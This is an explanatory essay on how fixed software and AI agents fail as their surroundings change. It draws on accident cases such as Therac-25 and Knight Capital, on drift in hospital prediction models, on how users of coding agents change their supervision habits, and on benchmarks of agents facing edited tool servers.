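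After the Therac-25 accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, looked for the same fault in his Therac-20. He had noticed that its fuses blew whenever a new class of students started using it. The students edited the settings in unusual ways and triggered the same software error, but protective circuits stopped the beam, so the error was just a nuisance. The software was safe only if something outside it stopped the beam when the settings disagreed, and on the Therac-25 nothing did. The refund agent's read-only database account was the same kind of barrier as the Therac-20's circuits.

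Patients' safety had apparently also depended partly on operators typing slowly, though nobody had written this down as a condition of using the machine. The Tyler clinic had used its machine for two years and treated more than 500 patients before the first of these accidents. Leveson (1995) notes in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, that the operator had become faster at typing with experience. The clinic's physicist had to practise before he could edit quickly enough to reproduce the fault, and an AECL engineer failed to reproduce it until the physicist told him to hurry.

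The Therac-25 is a weak example of unchanged software, however. One programmer adapted its code from an older machine over several years, and AECL's engineers borrowed routines from the Therac-20. The Therac-25 shared a fault with the Therac-20 but ran a different program. AECL also changed the switches that monitor the turntable in September 1985, after an earlier overdose, so even the Tyler machine probably changed during the two years.

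AECL's 1983 safety analysis correctly assumed that software does not degrade through wear or fatigue, the same point as the mathematical objection that Parnas dismissed. The analysis left out remaining programming errors and, without giving a reason, put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. Leveson and Turner regard the Therac-25 accidents as unusual because coding errors played a part. They say that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, including environmental conditions that the designers handled badly, which would make Ariane 5 the more typical case.

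### Knight Capital: an old flag with a new meaning

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million through a fault in the program that sent its orders to the market. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

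The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those out. An old function called Power Peg used to do this too, with a counter that stopped it once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was complete, if anyone had used it.

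In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote new code and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. They meant to delete the old Power Peg code at the same time. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened, seven servers read the flag correctly, but the eighth treated it as an instruction to run Power Peg and sent out small orders without stopping. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades.

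The old code was safe only as long as no order carried the flag. The flag stayed valid while its meaning changed, as with the new courier's "not delivered".

Nobody changed the program on the eighth server that July, so in a narrow sense an unchanged program was running in a changed environment. But Knight had broken the code seven years earlier, when its programmers changed it without checking the effects. The original Power Peg would presumably have stopped after filling the 212 orders, and the mistake would have cost far less. The case therefore combines Parnas's two causes, since a careless change damaged the code but did no harm until the environment changed too.

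Knight's attempted repair made things worse. Its staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, but customers' orders still arrived with the flag, so those servers started to run Power Peg too. An organization that restores an old version of its software also needs to restore the conditions in which that version worked. Likewise, returning an agent to last year's approved prompt may not help if the order database has changed since then.

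### How organizations move

AECL left out interlocks to avoid duplicating what the software did, Ariane's engineers kept working code to avoid the risk of changing it, and Knight skipped a second check to save effort. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a general explanation for such choices in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes work as moving within three limits. The organization fails if costs are too high, staff can't keep up if the workload is too heavy, and an accident happens if people work too unsafely. Managers push work away from the cost limit, and staff look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move work towards the limit of safe operation, although nobody wants this.

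Staff usually get quick, definite feedback on cost and effort, but they may get none on safety until an accident happens. Extra layers of protection can make this worse, because removing one has no visible effect while the others hold. The refund shop's inattentive reviewer saves an hour a day, and a manager who sees how quickly the queue moves may give the reviewer more drafts. Each step looks like an improvement until the new courier arrives.

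Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became a scholar of organizations, developed a similar idea from the worst friendly-fire accident in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. On 14 April 1994, two American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. An American radar aircraft was controlling both flights. Snook called the cause practical drift. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes his definition of the term as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures."

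Some of that uncoupling was in the orders and procedures. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the joint task force's staff hadn't tried to include Army helicopter missions in the daily flight orders. Nobody had set up a procedure for telling the air commanders about those missions either, although an officer had telephoned the task force's staff about this one the night before. The fighter pilots expected their aircraft to be the first in the zone that morning, as the written rules required, but the helicopter crews were used to flying in earlier.

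In Snook's account, each group had settled into habits that suited its own work. This did no harm while the groups rarely depended on each other, but it became dangerous when they suddenly did, because each assumed the others were following the written rules. An agent may be in the same position as the fighter pilots. If its prompt describes the official returns procedure but the warehouse staff have used a quicker one for years, the agent will rely on steps that nobody takes any more.

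People can also come to treat a warning sign as normal. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings, but engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, decided that the risk was acceptable and flew again. They did the same when worse damage appeared, and took each safe return as further evidence that the risk was acceptable. On the unusually cold morning of Challenger's launch, a joint failed and all seven crew members died.

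Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. NASA's engineers mostly followed the rules, but the standard for what counted as normal shifted. They looked closely at the evidence and got used to what they saw, unlike the inattentive reviewer, who no longer looks at it. The same could happen with a shop's refunds if its accountant first worried about 2 wrong payments a month, accepted 5 after a busy Christmas, and treated 10 as normal by summer.

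Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, uses the term asynchronous evolution for cases where one part of a system changes and related parts do not. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) takes the term from the psychologist Jacques Leplat and gives Ariane 5 as an example, since the trajectory changed and the software stayed the same. The idea is broader than drift because it doesn't require anyone to become careless. Engineers may plan a change thoroughly and still overlook a part that depended on the old arrangement. An unchanged agent is almost certain to be such a part whenever the systems around it change. Freezing the agent keeps its behaviour stable, but other people then have to notice every change that affects it.

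Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues (2019) brought similar ideas to machine learning in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. A socio-technical system is one in which people, rules and machines produce the results together. The paper describes five traps for designers who look only at the machine, two of which apply here. In the portability trap, people move a tool from one social setting to another without asking whether it still fits. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, so they may see reuse as a virtue rather than a risk. In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how a new tool changes the existing people and institutions around it.

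The Ariane 5 failure resembles a portability trap but lacks the social element, which a courtroom example shows. Suppose one court uses a score to decide which defendants need help getting to their hearings, and another uses the same score to decide whom to jail before trial. The calculation is the same, but in the second court a mistake can put someone in jail. The ripple effect would appear if judges in either court started to care more about what the score measures. Selbst and colleagues argue from concepts and examples, so their paper helps designers see what to look for but doesn't measure how often either trap causes harm.

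### Do we see drift only in hindsight?

Investigators write reports about accidents, not about the organizations that avoid them, so we can't use their reports to estimate how often a changed environment leads to an accident. Suppose 1,000 organizations reuse old software and 10 of them have an accident. Investigators find an unwritten assumption in 9 of the 10, but 900 of the other 990 organizations also had one. The accident rate is then about 1% both with and without an unwritten assumption, so the 9 cases wouldn't show that such assumptions are dangerous. The Ariane board mentioned that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential problems.

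The reports are much better evidence about individual causes. The Ariane board reran the software with the real trajectory, the physicist in Tyler reproduced the fault on demand, and Borger found the same error on a machine with its interlocks in place. These are close to experiments, and they show more clearly than a count of accidents could that a change in surroundings can turn harmless software into dangerous software.

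The evidence for theories of drift is weaker, because once we know how a story ends, the steps towards the end stand out. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave groups of readers accounts of a little-known nineteenth-century war and told each group a different outcome. Each group tended to think the outcome it was given had been the likely one all along. Readers of the Challenger story also know how it ended, so they are prone to the same bias.

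Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, summarizing Rasmussen's 1997 paper, reports his view that people never follow rules to the letter in practice, and that "human error" depends largely on which description of the task one takes as the norm. If so, an investigator can find a gap between rules and practice after any accident, and could have found one in a safe organization too, so the gap alone would explain very little about why the accident happened.

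Defenders of these theories can reply that the pressures are visible beforehand. An auditor can measure a reviewer's workload, count the checks that a company has dropped to save money, and ask whether anyone has told the air commanders about the helicopters. Rasmussen called for this kind of preparation in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, asking designers to state the preconditions of safe operation more explicitly and to give managers visible indicators of the safe limits. Defenders can also point to *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, which simulated the pressures he described and found that the organization moved towards the boundary of safety much as he had predicted. The simulation shows that the theory is coherent, but because it was built from Rasmussen's assumptions, it can't show that they hold for real companies.

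There were warning signs in the cases above. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent its staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg, but the e-mails were not meant as alerts, and staff generally didn't read messages of that type. In Chicago, the fuses had been blowing for as long as the clinic had owned its Therac-20. At one clinic with a Therac-25, the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and hardly any of them can have meant danger. People would have acted on the signals that mattered if they had known in advance which ones those were.

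So the reply only partly succeeds. It gives an organization good reason to watch its reviewers' workload and its missing checks, but nobody seems to have shown that such measures predict which organizations will have accidents. To show this, researchers would have to rate many organizations and then count their later accidents. The check that the Ariane board proposed is less open to the charge of hindsight, because an engineer could have compared the planned trajectory with the software's limit before the launch.

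### What carries over to AI agents

Several of these lessons apply almost directly to agents. The barrier that keeps an agent's fault harmless may belong to a team that has never heard of the agent. Like Ariane 4's flights, an agent's good record shows only that it did well in past conditions. Backups can also fail together, as the two guidance units did. If the shop uses a second copy of the same model to review the first copy's payments, both may rely on the courier's codes and make the same mistake.

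The theories of drift apply more to the people around an unchanged agent than to the agent itself. The refund agent doesn't get tired or learn shortcuts from last week's claims, because it starts each claim afresh. Rasmussen's pressures act on the manager who widens its permissions and the reviewer who reads its drafts. Staff who know that the agent is stable might wrongly assume that the whole arrangement is stable too.

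Engineers can also inspect ordinary software more directly than a language model. Ariane's engineers went through their code and found seven variables that might cause trouble. Nobody can produce a similar list of an agent's assumptions by reading its weights. The shop can still write down its own assumptions about couriers, limits and reviewers, but it will have to find the agent's by testing.

The largest difference is that an agent can notice a problem and ask about it. Ariane's software could not question an impossible velocity. The refund agent might read a customer's complaint that the driver "always leaves things next door", see that the record reads "not delivered", and pass the claim to the staff. This could prevent some failures that would have been certain with older software, which is a reason not to treat the accident cases as forecasts.

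But the agent can only notice what appears in its inputs, and most customers won't mention the neighbour. A clerk would be suspicious if the number of marked claims tripled after the database migration, but the agent sees only one claim at a time. Knight had a similar problem with ordinary software. One part of its system detected that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the part that was sending new ones.

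An agent's flexibility can also hide a change. If the database stops recording the courier's name, a conventional program may fail with an error, and someone will fix it. An agent can often infer the courier from the customer's letter and carry on. Its guess will usually be right, so the shop may not learn that the field is empty until the agent guesses wrong.

Answering an agent's questions also takes somebody's time. The Tyler operator had seen so many harmless error messages that when the machine stopped during the first overdose, she pressed the key to continue, as she normally did. If an agent asks too many unnecessary questions, its reviewers will learn to dismiss them in the same way. A manager under pressure to settle claims faster may then tell the agent to ask less often, or may stop staffing the queue that its questions go to, so that nobody answers the questions the unchanged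 agent keeps asking.

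## What records of deployed systems show about data and user habits

Accident investigators study organizations where something has already gone wrong. Studying a fixed system in ordinary use requires records of what it received, what it produced and what happened next, and hospitals keep such records better than most organizations. Many hospitals use prediction models, which turn a patient's record into a number such as the risk of a dangerous infection. Doctors and nurses then decide what to do. The model may stay the same for years while patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

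Hospital records are good evidence that an unchanged system's results can get worse when its surroundings change. But the systems in those records are prediction models, which aren't agents because they don't choose actions or look anything up, so we can't use the records to estimate how often this happens to agents.

### A sepsis alert in the first weeks of COVID-19

The University of Michigan's hospital used a model made by Epic Systems, a medical software company, to alert staff to patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In April 2020, the hospital switched the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes this as an extreme case of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in practice.

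The letter gives two explanations for the false alarms. The pandemic changed which patients were in the hospital, which would be covariate shift. It also changed what a fever meant, since a feverish patient might now have COVID-19 rather than bacterial sepsis. That would be concept drift, where the same input calls for a different answer. Both probably happened, but the letter has no figures that would separate their effects.

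Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the same model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

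Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. Wong and colleagues say this could explain the higher share of patients with alerts. But cancellations alone could explain only part of the increase. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have set off an alert, the original 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would be a rate of 14%. The other 410 alerts a day most likely came from patients with COVID-19.

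Wong and colleagues didn't measure accuracy, so those alerts may have been correct. But the researchers point out that many hospitals respond to a sepsis alert as if the infection were bacterial, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response. In that case the model would have met its specification without meeting the hospital's requirement that patients get suitable treatment sooner.

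The change was quick, but a count of alerts would have missed its start. The hospitals had 921 alerts a day in the week of their first COVID-19 cases, and this fell to 911 the following week because they had fewer patients. Over the same period, the share of patients with alerts rose from 9% to 11%. At Michigan, nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused them between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

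The model may not have worked well even before the pandemic. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) notes that outside evaluations found it poor at identifying the right patients in routine use. The pandemic therefore shows how quickly a model's alerts can change, but it is a less clear example of changed surroundings making a working system fail.

Most shifts are less dramatic. Finlayson and colleagues list changes in technology, in the population and in people's behaviour, and several of their examples resemble the refund shop's problems. Laboratories adopted a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, so a detectable level no longer meant the same thing. The courier's "not delivered" also changed meaning. When American hospitals were paid differently for sepsis than for other causes of death, their staff recorded sepsis more often. After a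 celebrity's diagnosis, people with few or no symptoms may ask for tests, which changes the patients a model is used on without any decision by the hospital.

### When the ranking holds but the risks are wrong

Slow changes often damage a model's calibration first. A model is well calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, so about 10 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. Calibration differs from discrimination, the ability to tell higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the c-statistic, the chance that a patient who has the event got a higher predicted risk than a patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. If a fault made a well-calibrated model predict 10% instead of 5% and 20% instead of 10%, the model would rank patients as before and keep its c-statistic, but its predictions would be twice as high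 as they should be.

If doctors suggest a biopsy to every man whose predicted risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%, a model that overestimates the risk will lead to many unnecessary biopsies (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*).

One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the score predicted 56 deaths per 1,000 operations, and the actual number was 41. By the end, it predicted 76, and the actual number was 28. The c-statistic, which measures how well the score distinguishes patients who die from those who survive, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, with no steady decline.

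The patients had become older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack, so their scores went up. Meanwhile, surgery became safer. The researchers suggest that better anaesthesia, operations and aftercare made surgeons more willing to accept risky patients. EuroSCORE relied on an assumption about how dangerous surgery was that became less accurate each year. If a hospital had still used the score as its benchmark in 2011, a unit with average patients and a death rate of 5% would have looked better than expected, although its patients died almost twice as often as the average.

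Choosing a different type of model doesn't seem to prevent this. Researchers used 2003 data from American veterans' hospitals to build several models of kidney injury risk, from simple regression to neural networks. By 2012 all of them overestimated the risk, though their c-statistics stayed close to 0.75.

A model can also look poorly calibrated because it is working. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model flags high-risk patients and doctors then treat them effectively, fewer of them will have the event. The predictions will then look too high, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the treatment. A hospital that saw only the gap between predictions and events couldn't tell whether its model had become outdated or was helping doctors prevent events.

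The harm from an old model may be small. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* gives the example of a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and used on patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case than it would have in its own period and raised seven more false alarms. These extra errors matter, but staff on a busy ward might not notice them.

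### Monitoring before the outcomes are known

Researchers found EuroSCORE's drift by comparing its predictions with years of recorded deaths. Kopanitsa's study tests whether a hospital can detect drift sooner. It follows four AI systems at one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models, their inputs or their alert thresholds. The table compares each system's results before deployment with its results from the seventh month onwards. A calibration slope of 1 means that the predicted risks have the right spread. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, with the high risks too high and the low risks too low.

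| What the system predicts | c-statistic before | c-statistic later | Calibration slope before | Calibration slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| A bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

For the first two systems, the c-statistic, which measures ranking, fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, while the calibration slopes had already dropped below 0.9. A hospital that monitored only ranking would have noticed the decline late. Ranking worsened more in the system that used scans.

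Kopanitsa then looked for signs that staff could have seen at the time. The decline in calibration had little connection with changes in patients' demographics. It had a much stronger connection with missing inputs and, for three of the four systems, with late data. In the two systems used in acute care, the gaps were mostly missing recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished forms. A hospital can count such gaps on the day they occur, but it has to wait up to two weeks to learn whether a patient had sepsis, and up to eight weeks for some diagnoses.

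The refund shop could apply this idea by counting missing courier scans each day. Its database migration marked orders "not delivered" wherever a scan was missing, so the count would have given a warning even though the shop didn't know which parcels had arrived. The count wouldn't have helped when management decided to send new goods instead of refunds, because that change didn't cause any data to go missing.

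The study covers four systems in one organization and reports only associations, so some other change could have caused both the missing data and the poorer calibration. It also excluded systems that staff had retrained or adjusted, which may have been the ones staff were monitoring. Part of the initial drop may reflect only the move from clean test data to live records. The further decline after six months is better evidence that something kept changing.

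### How users of a coding agent change their habits

The people who supervise a system also change, and there are records of this from real agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

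Experienced users seem to be checking less, like the refund shop's reviewer, who stopped opening the order records. But they also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.) Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to watch it and step in when something looks wrong.

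More automatic approval therefore doesn't necessarily mean less oversight. Suppose the shop's reviewer stopped approving drafts one by one and instead checked the daily totals and a few odd-looking claims. This reviewer would approve far more payments without seeing them, but would probably notice that the number of marked claims had tripled after the migration, which a colleague who clicked "approve" 300 times might miss. This works only if the reviewer can still stop or recover a payment. Software is well suited to this kind of oversight because programmers can usually test code before they release it.

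However, neither average measures the share of errors that users catch, so the figures don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. When Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive, and 5% from users who had changed their minds. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where the agent needs more help. The averages also don't show whether people interrupt in the same sessions where they have turned on automatic approval. Some users may watch closely while others have stopped looking.

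It's also unclear how much individual users changed. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so a user needed about five sessions a day to reach 750 by then. These heavy users may have been unusually comfortable with the agent from the start, while more cautious users may have given up or used it less.

The agent also changed. Anthropic released new models and kept improving the product, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and staff interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. But better models don't seem to explain everything. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September to over 45 in early January, and the growth was smooth, without the jumps one would expect at each new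 release. These turns then got somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

People may also supervise agents less on more complex tasks. In data from Anthropic's other customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. An organization that gives a trusted agent longer jobs may therefore supervise it less without deciding to.

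### Endoscopists without their assistant

An organization that relies on people to catch errors needs them to stay able to do so. The most discussed evidence that they may lose this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors did without such a tool once they were used to having it, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

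Four Polish centres introduced the AI tool at the end of 2021 as part of a trial, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had been in practice for almost 28 years on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

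The centres also became busier after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which made room for more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The centres with the highest initial detection rates saw the largest falls, perhaps partly because those initial rates were high by chance.

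On the days with AI, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also fewer than the 28.4% before they had the tool, even though earlier trials had found that AI raises detection by about eight percentage points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the earlier trials exaggerated the benefit because the doctors in them had also become worse at working without AI.

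The Polish records show that detection fell within months, but not why, because the tool, the caseload and the mix of patients changed at nearly the same time. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded factors, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. In their reply to letters, they called the study hypothesis-generating. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) likewise treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

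A newer trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of an AI tool. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% afterwards, but the improvement from first to last was not significant once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination.

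This counts against a large, general loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. The margin of error for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%. The measure also leaves out the smallest polyps, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed, since those doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

Even a real decline in unaided detection might be acceptable. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the examination, such as viewing the whole bowel wall. They think this shift becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. Similarly, the refund shop could accept a reviewer who had forgotten how to draft payments but could still recognize a bad one.

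How well people recognize a tool's mistakes while using it is a separate question, and closer to the reviewer's job. Finlayson and colleagues cite a case in which radiologists who relied too much on a detection system for breast scans became worse at finding disease. Sánchez's review includes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another experiment, wrong advice from a model misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. Most of this evidence comes from small studies or artificial tasks. It also covers only how people behave when a tool is wrong, so it doesn't show whether they become less careful over months of use. A shop that blames a reviewer's lapse on months of good drafts may be mistaken, because the reviewer could have been missing errors since the first day.

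## Experiments that change the environment and keep the model fixed

In the Polish colonoscopy centres, several things changed at once, so nobody could tell which of them lowered detection. An experimenter can avoid this by changing one thing and holding the rest still. The usual design gives the same model the same task in the original environment, E, and again in E′, after a controlled change to its tools, data, rules or permissions. If s is the score, the effect of the change over n tasks is

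effect = (1/n) Σ [s(task i in E′) − s(task i in E)]

A language model's output varies from run to run, so researchers need many tasks, or several runs of each, before they can attribute a difference to the change in environment. Anthropic has used similar reruns to study incidents in its own tests where agents had received a false statement about their environment.

The choice of score matters too, because a changed environment can lead to three outcomes. The task may fail, as when the refund agent can't pay anybody because the payment tool no longer works. The task may succeed against the user's interest, as when the agent pays a claim as instructed but the parcel is with a neighbour. Or the agent may cross a boundary, for example by deleting an order record it has no authority to delete. Boundary crossings can happen whether the task fails or succeeds, so a researcher who scores only success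 will miss them.

### Edited tool servers

Agents reach many outside systems through a tool server, a program that offers them tools. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs the tool accepts. An agent usually knows little else about the tool, so it may treat the description as an instruction. The people who run the server can rewrite that description without telling the agent's owner.

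In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked at how often tools change. They collected 9,273 published versions of 515 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%.

Many old versions no longer ran, so instead of replaying this history, the researchers had a language model edit the code of 123 real servers with 1,272 tools. It could make 11 kinds of modification, from rewording a description to adding, replacing or removing a tool, but had to keep the servers' original functions intact. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced by three and five rounds of editing. A typical task needed about four tool calls, with 26 tools to choose from. Another language model graded the results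 from 1 to 10.

| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 5.72 | −10.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.07 | −12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 4.96 | −13.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
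| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.46 | 4.13 | −7.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.93 | +2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

Scores fell for nine of the 12 models. The two weakest held steady, probably because they were already failing most tasks. GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in the top three rows, scored almost the same on the original servers, so an organization choosing among them couldn't have learned from a test before deployment that Opus would lose about a third as much as the other two.

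One task shows how a small edit can do this. A user asked for a planning file listing next Wednesday morning's high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The ticket tool's original description said that the departure station could be given as a name or a code. The agent entered the cities' names, got every train between them and earned a perfect score. The edited description still allowed either, but added that another tool could look up the code. The agent then looked up codes first and searched only between two particular stations, so its list left out the other trains and its score fell to 5.

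The old call would still have worked. The ticket tool had also gained an optional price filter, so the wording wasn't the only change, but the agent's detour followed the new wording. The user would receive a list of real trains and might never learn that it was incomplete.

The errors made by GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 fit this case. Their planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35%, while malformed tool calls and wrong tool choices hardly increased. The agents could still use the tools, but they put the steps together less well.

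These losses may be somewhat inflated. The researchers had checked with trial runs that the tasks were solvable on the original servers, so almost any change would probably have lowered the average a little. They also tested the three models on 50 older versions of real servers, where scores were 4% to 12% lower than on the current versions. This test reverses the order in which an organization would update its servers, and an older version may simply lack something that a task written for the current one needs.

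### Renamed fields, look-alike tools and removed features

The train agent's new description suggested a different way to work. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested milder changes that kept every tool's meaning the same. They renamed parameters, added out-of-date examples to descriptions, and placed a look-alike tool with an overlapping description beside the right one. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, which they ran on 300 dialogues and 200 single requests.

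In the dialogues, one look-alike tool accounted for most of the drop in accuracy. All the changes together lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points, from 76.3% to 71.3%. The look-alike alone lowered it by 4.7 points, edited descriptions by 1.3, and changes to the parameters by 0.7.

Each of the 300 dialogues had offered only one tool, so the agent had no choice to make until the look-alike was added. An agent that already chooses among 26 tools might cope better with one more, but adding a tool was also the most harmful kind of edit in MCPEvol-Bench, where it lowered scores by about a point out of 10. That estimate is rough, because Liu and colleagues divided each loss evenly among the edits a server had received. They also found that rewriting tool descriptions lowered scores by about 0.8 points, a far larger loss than in the 300 dialogues, probably because their tasks took several steps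 and a new description could change the order of those steps.

Most of the failures that Chattopadhyay and colleagues caused were easy to detect. After the changes, Qwen3.5-9B got 67 calls wrong that it had previously made correctly, 22 in the dialogues and 45 in the single requests. A simple format check would have caught 65 of them, because the calls were invalid or incomplete (for example, missing a required field). GPT-4o-mini was less affected, and its accuracy on the single requests fell from 86.5% to 84.0%.

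Real changes often go beyond names and descriptions. A shop that introduces payment by instalments needs new records, new links between records and new tools, all at once. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, a system that simulates such changes. It represents a business as a graph, in which the points are data fields and the arrows are either relations between fields or tools that lead from one field to another. A proposed change edits the graph, and a language model then rewrites the data, tools and code tests to match.

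The benchmark starts with a simulated online shop that has 1,000 products and 51 tools. In each of 50 histories, the shop gains a feature, then gains shortcuts through its existing data, and then loses some features. Each history has four versions, including the original shop, which makes 200 in total. With 20 versions of an airline booking system, the benchmark has 3,300 tasks. The table gives the average share of a task's steps that each model completed in the shop.

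| Model | Original | Feature added | Shortcuts added | Features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56% | 65% | 77% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 46% | 62% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53% | 52% | 49% | 46% |
| Qwen3-235B | 59% | 63% | 46% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 57% | 54% | 45% |

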